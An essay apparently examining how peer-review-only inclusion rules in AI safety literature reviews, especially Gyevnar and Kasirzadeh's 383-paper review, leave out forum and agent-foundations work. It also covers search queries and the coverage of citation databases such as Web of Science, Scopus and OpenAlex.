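# Peer-Review-Only Rules in AI Safety Literature Reviews and the Omission of Forum and Agent-Foundations Research

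## Where AI safety research is published and why reviews must choose

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Its researchers work in universities, AI companies and small nonprofits. Some write for journals and conferences, while others post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, or essays on web forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. A literature review collects a field's work on a question and summarizes what it shows, so anyone who reviews AI safety has to decide which of these sources to include.

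Academic reviews usually include only work that has passed peer review, in which a journal or conference has experts assess a paper before accepting it. This rule excludes a great deal of AI safety research. It most affects conceptual research, which advances more by definitions and arguments than by experiments, and agent foundations, a theoretical branch whose researchers often publish on forums first and sometimes nowhere else.

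### Informal surveys and systematic reviews

Many overviews of a research field are informal. An expert reads widely, picks out what seems important and explains how it fits together. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) did this for a set of unsolved problems about rational agents, and they call the result an "informal survey". Such a survey can be excellent, but a reader who notices a missing paper cannot tell whether the author thought it weak or never came across it.

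A systematic review is meant to remove that doubt. Reviewers fix a search and selection procedure in advance and report it fully enough for others to repeat. The method developed in medicine, where Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research, maintains a standard handbook. *Chapter I* of that handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024) describes reviews that collect the evidence fitting pre-specified criteria, using methods set down beforehand in a protocol. This is meant to control bias, which Cochrane names as the main problem with ad hoc searching. A reviewer with no fixed rule can keep the evidence that suits the argument and drop the rest without saying so.

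A review's inclusion rule is the set of stated conditions that a work must meet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, reviews safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its protocol, written before the review began, covers scope, search strategy, selection criteria and analysis. The inclusion rule admits only works that explicitly connect AI systems with the development of safety cases, and it excludes general writing on AI ethics or governance. Readers who disagree with this rule can still tell what the review leaves out.

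Repeatability guards against a reviewer's favouritism but does not correct a bad rule. Two teams that both search only journals will agree with each other and miss the same forum posts. Cumpston and colleagues acknowledge that a full review in medicine often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, and much of AI safety moves faster than that.

### Who checks the work, and what stays on record

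Journals offer the strongest checking and permanence. Expert reviewers read the manuscript before acceptance, and the journal then issues an archival publication. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue for this field, defines this as a permanent, citable version of record, meaning the definitive form of the work. But journal publication takes time, and reviewers are often poorly matched to the subject. In a survey of existing venues, the founders of the Alignment Journal complain that traditional journals are slow and that many lack familiarity with the alignment literature and the problems behind it. (Alignment research, a large part of AI safety, tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend.) The founders are describing their competitors, so their criticisms should be given somewhat less weight.

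In machine learning, conferences matter more than journals. Authors submit by a deadline, organisers recruit many of the reviewers from among those authors, and accepted papers usually appear in permanent proceedings. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a special track on AI alignment at its 2025 conference and published the papers as a separate 586-page issue (AAAI, 2025). IASEAI, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, has its own proceedings series, with papers dated July 2026. A review limited to peer-reviewed work therefore still has plenty of safety research to cover. However, the Alignment Journal's founders say that conferences reward short-term gains in capability over conceptual understanding and often have no place for research outside conventional computer science.

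Workshops are smaller meetings, many of them attached to a conference. Their organisers select the papers, usually after a lighter review, and most workshops produce no formal publication. Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, reports on an exception, a conference journal for alignment whose first issue carried nine workshop papers.

arXiv is the main home of preprints, which are papers that authors post publicly without peer review or ahead of it. Volunteer moderators look at each submission only briefly and do not test its argument. According to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*, they check that a paper is in the right subject area and would interest professional researchers, and if nothing looks wrong, they take no action and the paper goes up. Once arXiv has announced a paper, the paper stays part of the permanent scholarly record.

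Two recent changes have made arXiv a less neutral channel. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions roughly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and attributes part of the rise to AI tools. arXiv responded in October 2026 by limiting each author to two new submissions per month. The other change affects conceptual work more directly. Since 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only with proof that a journal or conference has already accepted them after peer review (Singh, 2025). A purely argumentative essay may therefore need to pass peer review before its author can post it there as a "preprint", while forums have no such requirement.

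Laboratory reports and blog posts need no outside approval before publication. A company or nonprofit publishes on its own website, perhaps after colleagues have read a draft, and the text stays available as long as the owner keeps the page up. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) assembled a dataset of the field that included 479 items from the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, along with 323 reports that they list as available only as PDFs and dozens of posts from individual researchers' blogs.

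LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are harder to classify. LessWrong is a public site where people have long discussed AI, and its moderators review every newcomer's first comment. The Alignment Forum shares LessWrong's software, database and staff but restricts who may post. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, in 2021 some 50 to 100 members could post without review and could promote other people's posts to the site. Everyone else's submissions go into a queue. According to the Forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, these authors get a decision within three days and, if rejected, at least one sentence of explanation. Meanwhile, the post is already live on LessWrong, where its author can keep editing it.

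The Alignment Forum does screen contributions, but mostly by judging people and fit. The LessWrong post *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* objected to how opaque admission is, and the site's team replied that it basically never invites anyone without a long record of good alignment work. Readers scrutinize the arguments themselves after publication, through votes and comments, and they do so unevenly. The opening post of the *Embedded Agency* series has 42 comments, while the post on world-models has 16. The forum's founders have described this process as a faster kind of peer review, but it lacks the usual editor who assigns reviewers and waits for their reports before making a decision. Its advantage over most journals is that anyone can read the objections.

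Blog posts, forum posts and technical reports that appear without outside peer review are all informal sources. Other fields call such material grey literature.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents are and how they reason, decide and stay stable. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to reach goals. Researchers do this work to understand advanced AI.

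The first is how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. Standard theories place the agent outside the world. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He can hold the entire game in his head, so he picks the button presses with the best result. Their second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else in it, and her own decision is one more fact about the world that she might predict.

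That last point makes it hard for an agent to evaluate an action it knows it will not take. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will not take the $5, it assigns that action a probability of zero, and the usual formula for what would follow from the action, P(B|A) = P(B and A)/P(A), becomes 0/0.

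An agent that relies on proofs can choose a $5 bill over a $10 bill. Suppose it searches for a proof about what each bill would bring, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 brings more, and otherwise takes the $10. If it found a proof of the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it would take the $5. The sentence would then be true, because the agent would not have taken the $10, and logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. The agent can therefore prove that the sentence is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. Given enough time to search, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

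The other question concerns logical facts that an agent has not yet computed. Few people know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and they could find out only by calculation, not by observing the world. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this kind of ignorance, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

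Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, offered a partial solution. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A reasoner meets their standard if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited loss. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this standard and proves that any reasoner meeting it has many sensible habits, such as settling on a probability of about 10% that a distant digit of π is a 7 when the digits are hard to predict. The researchers call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

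A referee can check the proofs in *Logical Induction* line by line. Much of *Embedded Agency* consists of examples and distinctions, so a referee has to judge whether it frames the problem well, which is harder to verify.

Both came out of MIRI, not a university department, and the discussion around them developed online. The EA Forum's wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum* traces the site back to an Agent Foundations Forum from around 2015, which it replaced in 2018. In a statement that the EA Forum reproduces, the site's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or conference, but a website looked more promising for a field that still had to form its standards. Academic incentives probably pushed the same way. A university career depends on formal publications, and if the Alignment Journal's founders are even partly right about the existing venues,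 a young academic would have struggled to place this work in them, while researchers at a nonprofit did not have to try.

Demski and Garrabrant's post *Decision Theory* appeared on 31 October 2018 as part of a forum sequence, an ordered series of posts that develops one body of ideas. The arXiv version of *Embedded Agency* followed in February 2019. Kirchner and colleagues, whose dataset included 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, found that theoretical research tends to appear on the forum and applied research on arXiv. A review that selects work by venue therefore also selects, to some degree, by subject matter.

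### Three inclusion rules

The strictest option is to include only peer-reviewed work. Specialists have then already vetted every work, and another team can rerun the search. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) come close to this rule in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two databases of indexed, mostly peer-reviewed work, then added some arXiv papers by snowballing, which means following references and citations from works already found. They acknowledge that the focus on peer review excludes "a significant portion of the AI safety landscape" and that they did not cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Their use of arXiv papers suggests that a pure peer-review rule is hard to follow in this field.

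A preprint rule admits preprints as well as peer-reviewed work. It catches research months or years earlier than a peer-review-only rule and is still easy to apply, since anyone can check whether a paper is on a preprint server. But it selects work by format. arXiv moderators do not assess whether a paper's argument holds, so a forum essay that the rule excludes can qualify within days if its author typesets and uploads it.

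The widest option is a stated-standard rule, under which a review accepts any work that meets the reviewer's written conditions, wherever it appeared. These conditions might concern the author's track record, the clarity of the claim, or whether other researchers have built on it. A review can collect widely without applying such a rule. Kirchner and colleagues gathered everything from books to interview transcripts, found large differences in form and quality, and then restricted most of their analysis to the Alignment Forum and arXiv, which is a choice by venue. To apply a stated standard, the reviewer has to do the judging that a journal would otherwise have done, consistently and over thousands of posts.

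The choice of rule depends on what each one leaves out and from which kinds of research, whether the wider rules make a review less rigorous or only more work, and whether forum research could change form so that even a strict reviewer would find it.

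## How a peer-review-only review selects its papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh published *AI Safety for Everyone* in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They asked which risks AI safety research addresses over the life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning, and what remedies researchers have proposed. They also challenged a framing common in public discussion, which treats AI safety as the effort to prevent existential risk, the risk that advanced AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They worry that this framing shuts out researchers with other concerns, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt the predictions resist safety measures in general. Their evidence against it is the make-up of the literature, so how they selected papers matters more than it would in a review that only catalogued methods.

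### From 2,783 candidates to 383 papers

The search of the Web of Science and Scopus databases closed on 1 November 2023. The researchers matched their query against each paper's title, abstract and author-supplied keywords. A paper matched if it contained at least one term from each of three groups. An asterisk stands for any ending, so `safe*` matches both "safety" and "safely".

| Group | Terms (any one is enough) |
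|---|---|
| AI | AI, AGI, frontier AI, artificial intelligence, artificial general intelligence, artificial superintelligence, or any of machine, supervised, unsupervised, semi-supervised or reinforcement learning |
| Safety | `safe*`, `robust*`, `align*` |
| Life cycle: design | design, `develop*`, architecture, `model*`, framework, system |
| Life cycle: deployment | `deploy*`, `distribut*`, `data*`, `train*`, `fine-tun*` |
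| Life cycle: operation | `operat*`, `interact*`, online |
| Life cycle: decommissioning | `decomission*` (so spelled), `remov*`, `eras*`, `delet*` |

Almost any machine-learning abstract mentions a model, data or a system, so the life-cycle terms remove little applied work. Most of the narrowing comes from the safety group, which has only three terms: "safe", "robust" and "align". "Robust" is a common word in statistics and engineering for a method that tolerates noisy or unusual data, and many authors use it without AI safety in mind. The group has no term for existential risk, decision theory or corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down), so a paper on one of those subjects gets through only if it also uses one of the three terms.

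The researchers then snowballed from 11 seed papers that they considered highly influential in AI safety. Some are well-known lists of the field's problems, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2022). Others are more specialized, including a survey of machine unlearning (making a trained model forget some of its data) and a workshop paper on deep learning in safety-critical perception. None of the 11 is an agent-foundations paper, and snowballing tends to find papers closely related to the seeds.

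After removing duplicates, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had 2,666 papers from the databases and 117 from snowballing. They applied the same three exclusion criteria first to titles and abstracts, then to full texts. They dropped a paper if it did not focus mainly on AI or a closely related subfield, if its stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, or if its contribution applied only to one narrow domain and offered nothing for AI safety in general. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

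Four of the seed papers appear in the reference list as arXiv papers, so the researchers call their review one of "primarily" peer-reviewed research. Their preprint does not report how many of the 117 snowballed papers survived screening, or how many papers each criterion excluded, so readers cannot work out what share of the 383 never went through peer review. Writers describing the review also tend to drop the qualifier. For example, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), an article for a general audience, describes all 383 as peer-reviewed.

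### Three agent-foundations abstracts against the query

*Logical Induction*, the MIRI paper on assigning probabilities to logical statements, is a good first test of the query. The words "learn" and "learns" appear six times in its abstract, but neither "machine learning" nor any other term from the AI group does. No word in the abstract begins with "safe", "robust" or "align", and there is no life-cycle term. Garrabrant and colleagues write about algorithms, statements, markets and traders, and none of those words is in the query. Even with "AI safety" as an author keyword, the query would have missed the paper, which would still have lacked a match in the third group, the life-cycle terms.

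A shorter version by the same researchers, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), appeared in the refereed proceedings of a conference on rationality and knowledge. Its abstract describes "bounded reasoners" and their "desirable properties", and also fails on all three groups.

The failure of *Logical Induction* is weak evidence about peer review itself, because the paper came out as a preprint and would be hard to find in these databases anyway. The shorter version did pass peer review, but its abstract still fails. Another peer-reviewed test case is *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), a paper in the *Journal of Philosophy* about how a rational agent should choose. Evidential decision theory favours the action that would be the best news about the world, while causal decision theory favours the action that would bring about the best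 results. Levinstein and Soares present counterexamples to both and propose functional decision theory, under which an agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The difference matters when the same procedure runs in more than one place, for instance because someone has predicted the agent's choice by simulating it.

This paper is agent-foundations research in both origin and subject. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) announced it, while it was still a preprint, as the institute's own proposal for a general-purpose decision theory, and identified Soares as MIRI's executive director. But the abstract is about "theories of rational action" and mentions agents without calling them artificial. It contains no term from the AI group or the safety group, so the query misses this paper too, although it satisfies the peer-review rule.

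Human screeners would probably have excluded the paper even if it had turned up some other way. A screener who read only the title and abstract would have found no focus on AI and no stated need for safe algorithms, and would have been right to exclude it under the first two criteria. A reader has to know who wrote the paper, and why that institute studies decision theory, to see how it relates to AI safety.

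The filter does let some closely related theory through. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares and three co-authors, among their representative works. Its abstract discusses AI systems and how to make an agent shut down safely, which is enough to match every group in the query. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also cite work on rational agents that rewrite their own code or tamper with their own reward signals. Soares is an author of *Corrigibility*, *Logical Induction* and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which all belong to the same research programme, but the query separates them by vocabulary. It can admit theory presented as AI safety work but mostly excludes the more basic theory underneath it.

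### What the 383 papers contain

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read the selected papers, added their own keywords to the author-supplied ones, and sorted the papers into eight types of risk, building on a scheme from DeepMind's safety team. The largest type was noise and outliers, which covers systems that fail on corrupted, mislabelled or unusual data. Lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing inside a neural network, came next, followed by system misspecification, which includes poor modelling choices and misunderstood requirements. After these came, in order, lack of control enforcement, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and non-stationary distributions (data that change over time).

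The smallest of the eight was "undesirable behavior". It includes corrigibility, self-modification and wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its reward signal instead of doing the task. It also includes papers that address existential risk directly. The three papers cited as examples of direct work on existential risk are all by Roman Yampolskiy.

The papers' methods also lean toward engineering. The largest group developed and tested algorithms, for example to classify noisy data or resist attacks. About 10% offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. According to Kasirzadeh, roughly two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested concrete remedies, and only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction.

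The two researchers conclude from this that AI safety is broad and continues older kinds of safety engineering. They compare work on noisy data to reliability engineering, work on keeping a learning agent within limits to control theory, and training agents in simulators to using flight simulators in aviation. They see existential risk as one concern among many and argue that policymakers should not define the field by it.

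### The case for restricting a review to peer-reviewed work

The rule lets other people check the selection. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh name their databases, closing date, search terms and exclusion criteria. The keyword test above is possible only because they did. A reviewer's choice among forum posts is much harder to document in a way that another person could follow.

The published query may be incomplete, though. "Machine learning" and "robust" occur together in very many abstracts, and 2,666 papers seems few for such a broad search. The researchers probably applied another limit that their preprint does not mention. Another team could dispute the search terms but might struggle to reproduce the total.

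Peer review also brings in judges who are independent of the authors and their circle. The blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* is an unusually open account of one such review. Its author had refereed a paper on functional decision theory by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky for a philosophy journal, and had recommended another round of major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it had already gone through one round and still had serious problems. The referee then published the report, partly to explain why the theory was gaining so little acceptance among academic philosophers.

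Philosophers were evidently willing to consider the idea, since the *Journal of Philosophy* accepted Levinstein and Soares's paper on the same theory. They accepted one presentation of it and turned down another. A reviewer with no training in decision theory could not easily make that distinction, but a peer-review rule lets them rely on referees' judgment without extra work. Referees make mistakes, but a forum post may never have faced a hostile specialist.

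The argument for a peer-review-only rule that best fits this field is independence from the forums. The people who write forum posts are largely the same people who vote on and cite them. If a reviewer treats prominence there as a sign of importance, the review will inherit that community's priorities, including its view of which risks matter. A search across engineering, medicine and computer science can find people who work on unsafe AI and have never read LessWrong. This is the strongest reason for Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's approach, since they were asking whether one community's picture of AI safety matches what researchers in general do.

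The reviewers' selection was not fully independent of the AI safety field. They chose seed papers they considered influential within AI safety, and they started their risk categories from the work of a safety team at a leading AI company. But this material came mostly from machine learning, and nothing comparable brought agent foundations research into the review.

### How far the filter explains the result

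A critic can object that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found mostly engineering work because they searched where engineers publish, using engineers' terms. This objection weakens some of their claims more than others.

A few hundred papers are enough to establish that a great deal of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, and including the missing forum posts would not change this. It is therefore wrong to describe the published literature on AI safety as consisting only of work on existential risk.

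The choice of search terms affects claims about proportions far more. If noise and outliers is the largest category and undesirable behavior the smallest, the query is one obvious reason. The search term `robust*` retrieves papers on noise and outliers almost by definition. For example, the researchers cite a method for making predictions from data with outliers, from the *Journal of Process Control*. The word "safe" causes a similar problem. They cite at least three papers on "safe semi-supervised learning", a technique for training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data. There, "safe" usually means that adding the unlabelled data will not make the results worse than training on the labelled data alone, which few people would call AI safety.

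These papers fit Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's broad definition of the field, and the two could argue that the papers belong in the review because reliable predictions are part of safety. But then the result is broad partly because the definition is. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), researchers have reached no consensus on what makes a topic count as AI safety, so screeners applying the motivation criterion had to make that judgment themselves for each of the 2,783 papers.

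The researchers anticipate much of the objection about sources. They acknowledge that safety research often appears first on preprint servers, and that snowballing from prominent arXiv papers does not make up for leaving out the rest. They say a comprehensive study would include a detailed analysis of what appears on the forums, and they recommend one. They call their findings valuable but not exhaustive, and add that they do not mean to diminish existential risk. These statements fairly answer any charge that they hid the filter, but they do not show that the proportions would hold up without it.

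They also admit that adding their own keywords to papers introduces some bias, but their answer here is weaker. They consider the effect minimal because there were 383 papers. A large sample evens out random errors, but it doesn't correct a consistent tendency to read papers in one way.

The caveats are also less visible when the findings are used to argue for policy. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh uses the review to argue for mandatory robustness testing, a confidential database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's near-miss reports, and other measures against failures that people can already observe. The article answers the objections that fixes for present systems will not scale to superintelligence and that talk of extinction usefully concentrates attention and money, but it does not discuss what the search left out. The recommendations may well be good, but one can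 argue for them without claiming that published papers represent the whole field.

The same two researchers have since searched more widely, which partly tests the objection. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) started with the 383 papers and added 1,397 more from 35 organizations, including MIRI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and from a number of individual researchers. They kept the earlier selection criteria except for peer review, and collected papers up to 9 July 2025. One of them then read the titles and abstracts of all 1,780 papers and gave each paper up to three detailed risk labels. The table totals those labels by type.

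| Type of risk | Rank among the 383 papers | Labels among the 1,780 papers | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 1 | 339 | 6 |
| Lack of monitoring | 2 | 593 | 2 |
| System misspecification | 3 | 795 | 1 |
| Lack of control enforcement | 4 | 367 | 5 |
| Unsafe exploration | 5 | 394 | 4 |
| Adversarial attacks | 6 | 314 | 7 |
| Non-stationary distributions | 7 | 470 | 3 |
| Undesirable behavior | 8 | no longer a type | – |
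| Domain-specific risks | not yet a type | 235 | 8 |

Noise and outliers fell from first place to sixth. Agent foundations also became more visible. The 2026 scheme includes a group of methods called theoretical foundations, in which decision theory received 74 labels and the formal theory of corrigibility received 32. The group accounts for about 9% of method labels.

The researchers also changed their description of the field. They had earlier presented AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, but in 2026 they wrote that it has mainly taken an anticipatory approach, aimed at risks from what AI systems will be able to do. In 2026, however, they were comparing AI safety with AI ethics, and almost any technical field would look anticipatory next to one that studies present injustices.

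The shift can't be attributed entirely to the wider sources, because the second collection also extends 20 months later, through a period when language models took over much of the field. The categories changed too. The contents of "undesirable behavior" were spread among the others, so it is unclear whether that type would still have come last. Robustness remained the largest group of methods, with about a quarter of the labels. The ranking of risks in *AI Safety for Everyone* is therefore best read as a description of its sample, but its finding that the field is broad seems well supported.

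Even the wider collection leaves out the forums, just as a peer-review rule would. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blog posts for a practical reason unrelated to quality. Blog posts usually lack useful metadata, the standard information about a text that their software needed.

### Sixteen articles on artificial general intelligence

McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, applied a stricter rule to a narrower question. They reviewed peer-reviewed research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at or above human level. On 26 August 2020 they searched Scopus, Web of Science and the Association for Computing Machinery's database, and accepted only journal articles in English. They excluded conference papers, arXiv papers, books, reviews and grey literature, although they acknowledge that publishing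 new work in peer-reviewed conference proceedings is normal in computer science.

The search produced 136 hits, or 97 after removing duplicates. The researchers excluded 80 of these based on titles and abstracts and another six based on full texts, leaving 11. They then checked the bibliographies of the eligible articles, found 18 more candidates and accepted five, bringing the total to 16.

McLean and colleagues' query required a term for AGI, such as "artificial superintelligence" or "technological singularity", together with a term such as "safety", `risk*` or `value*`. *Logical Induction* would have matched the second part by accident, because its abstract mentions traders with "finite risk tolerance" and the "truth values" of statements. It has no term for AGI, so the query would still have missed it. A more explicit paper on how to build a safe agent could have been rejected for a different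 reason, since they also excluded articles that dealt only with AGI algorithms, engineering or architecture.

The 16 articles are very different from the 383. Half are philosophical discussions of subjects such as how to confine an AGI or give it good values. Most of the others use formal models or assess whether existing laws and risk standards would be adequate. Even when two reviews both favour peer-reviewed work, their topic terms strongly affect which papers they find. Searching for `robust*` brings in many papers on machine-learning engineering, while searching for "technological singularity" brings in many on philosophy.

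The two teams also interpreted a shortage of papers in opposite ways. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found few papers on existential risk and took this as a sign that the field has other priorities. McLean and colleagues found few papers on AGI risk and concluded that the journals had a gap. They based this on a comparison with an earlier survey of catastrophic AGI risk by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, in which fewer than a third of the 314 references were peer-reviewed journal articles. The research existed, but it was mostly in books and commentaries, which the inclusion rule had removed. *AI Safety for Everyone* contains no such comparison, so its readers cannot tell how much of the shortage of papers on existential risk is due to a lack of interest and how much is due to where interested people publish.

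McLean and colleagues say that much of the excluded material shaped their own thinking, but they worry that policymakers may not take AGI risk seriously if the main arguments about it stay outside the journals. Bodies such as the World Health Organization base their advice on peer-reviewed research, and many legal and regulatory decisions also rely on it. McLean and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish more of the excluded work in peer-reviewed form.

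## What citation databases contain and miss

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, as did McLean and colleagues. These citation databases index publications and the citations between them, and the companies that run them decide which journals and proceedings to include. Reviewers search the databases for keywords in titles and abstracts and follow citations from one work to the next, but both methods usually miss forum posts.

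### How a work gets into a database

Web of Science and Scopus consist mainly of hand-picked journals, books and conference proceedings. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, accepts submissions only from publishers, and its in-house editors judge journals against 28 criteria, proceedings against 26 and books against 18 (*Editorial selection process*). The journal criteria in Clarivate's *Journal Eval Process 2024* (2024) include a peer review policy and an ISSN, the standard serial number of a periodical. A new journal that meets the 24 criteria for editorial quality enters Clarivate's entry-level list, the Emerging Sources Citation Index, without having to meet the other four, which concern impact.

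*Content policy and selection*, from Scopus's owner Elsevier, requires a journal to have peer-reviewed content, an ISSN, English abstracts and a regular publication schedule. A journal also needs some publication history before it can be considered, so a new title such as the Alignment Journal has to wait. An advisory board then weighs several things, including how often works in Scopus already cite the journal's articles. A journal whose readers mostly write forum posts would do badly on that measure. Neither company assesses single articles for entry, so a forum post cannot get in on its own merits.

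Scopus includes some preprints, but Elsevier keeps them separate from the main collection, and they do not add to its citation counts. They come from selected servers and go back only to 2017, so *Logical Induction*, which MIRI posted in 2016, is too early to be included.

Google Scholar crawls the open web for anything that resembles a scholarly article, and its requirements can be easy to meet. According to its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, if a researcher posts a PDF on a personal website with the title in large type, the authors below it and a bibliography at the end, the paper should normally appear within several weeks. The guidelines allow technical reports, so many of MIRI's PDFs should qualify.

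Forum posts fit Google Scholar's guidelines badly. The host site must consist mainly of scholarly articles, but LessWrong carries posts on many subjects. References must be formal citations under a heading such as "References", without free-form commentary, whereas forum writers tend to link to sources mid-sentence. Google Scholar also cannot index a paper whose sections are in separate files, much like the posts in a forum sequence. The guidelines do not ban forums, and a carefully formatted post might be indexed, but Google warns that automatic parsing errors can keep even proper papers out.

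OpenAlex, a free database run by a nonprofit, starts from records made by other organizations. Many come from Crossref, an agency where publishers register DOIs (digital object identifiers), which are permanent codes for documents. With each DOI, the publisher supplies the document's title, authors and sometimes references. OpenAlex's *Works Overview* puts the database's total at about 329 million works. The software tries to match each incoming record to an existing work by DOI or arXiv number or, if that fails, by title and author names. It adds unmatched records as new works, but drops any that have neither an identifier nor a usable title.

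A forum post has a title, so it would pass that last test, but OpenAlex never receives a record of it because none of the core inputs listed in OpenAlex's *How it's built* is a discussion forum. Authors can solve this by depositing a copy in a repository. OpenAlex used to treat repository records mainly as additions to what publishers had supplied, but according to OpenAlex's *Data update (repository source attribution fix)*, it now creates works from them directly.

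Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, combines this approach with crawling. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 50 sources, including Crossref, arXiv, publishers and the institute's own web crawler. Software extracts the bibliography from each PDF and links every entry to the paper in the collection with the most similar title and authors. By January 2023 the collection held 205 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links. The process depends heavily on PDFs, but forum posts are published as web pages.

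### Citations to and from a forum post

When a forum post links to a paper, the paper's citation count normally stays the same because the post is not in the database. Even if it were, it would often have no bibliography for the software to read. A long post that discusses ten papers closely therefore adds less to their citation counts than a passing mention in a conference paper would.

Databases differ in how they handle citations to works they don't index. Borrego and Urbano (2025) explain in *OpenAlex* that when an article in Web of Science or Scopus cites such a work, the database keeps a secondary entry for it. Searches don't retrieve this entry, but the citation stays on record. OpenAlex keeps only references to works it already contains. Web of Science and Scopus can therefore preserve a trace of a forum post that OpenAlex discards, but only if the citing paper is in their main collections.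 In AI safety, the citing paper is often a preprint, which is not in those collections.

Borrego and Urbano describe an article that listed nine references, of which OpenAlex had five. The missing four were three documents from the US Department of Education and a monograph. In November 2025, 64% of OpenAlex records had no references at all. Some of those documents never had any, but anyone who follows citations through OpenAlex could still miss relevant work. Keyword searches can miss it too, because 40% of the records lacked an abstract.

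### How much the databases cover

Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough comparison of coverage in *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI*. They took 2,515 highly cited English-language documents from 2006 in 252 subjects. In May and June 2019 they collected every citation to these documents that they could extract from each of six databases, and merged the lists into about three million citations. When a database lacked a citation that another had, they took this as a sign that it did not cover the citing work.

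In a study of six citation databases, Google Scholar contained 88% of the citations to documents that all six covered, and Web of Science contained 52%. Google Scholar was the only source for 26% of the citations. AI safety belongs mostly to computer science, but agent foundations also draws on mathematics and philosophy, so three of the study's subject areas are relevant.

| Database | Engineering and computer science | Physics and mathematics | Humanities, literature and arts |
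|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 88% | 90% | 87% |
| Microsoft Academic (closed in 2021) | 63% | 57% | 39% |
| Scopus | 61% | 64% | 31% |
| Dimensions | 54% | 59% | 29% |
| Web of Science | 48% | 59% | 25% |
| COCI (open citation data from Crossref) | 30% | 36% | 18% |

A reviewer who relies on Web of Science misses about half the citing literature in computer science and three-quarters of it in the humanities. Philosophers' work on decision theory is therefore likely to be harder to find there than work on neural networks.

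These percentages still overstate the coverage of all six databases. The total includes only citations that at least one of the six contained, so a forum post that none of them indexed does not lower any database's percentage. Martín-Martín and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect documents with no citation links. They also took the original documents from a Google Scholar list, which may favour Google Scholar somewhat, though they found reasons to think the advantage is small.

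Despite these numbers, systematic reviewers keep choosing Web of Science and Scopus because they offer more control over the search. Google Scholar shows at most 1,000 results per query, supports few search operators and offers no bulk export. Nobody outside Google knows exactly how it ranks results, either, so another team could not reliably repeat the search. Martín-Martín and colleagues conclude that in some cases no single database is both broad enough and controllable enough for a systematic review, and suggest using at least two.

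OpenAlex looks like the obvious compromise, since it is large and anyone can download it. *Scilit with the Integrated Impact Indicator Assessment* (2026) describes Google Scholar's coverage as probably larger, but notes that people can check this only case by case because Google releases no copy of its index. OpenAlex is easier to compare with the curated databases, Web of Science and Scopus. In *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024), Culbert and colleagues examined 16.8 million recent publications that all three contained and found that the average number of references in OpenAlex was comparable to the averages in the other two. But as Borrego and Urbano point out, the totals were 586 million references in OpenAlex, 725 million in Web of Science and 727 million in Scopus. The loss of references to works outside the database probably explains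 part of that gap, and references to forum posts would be among those lost.
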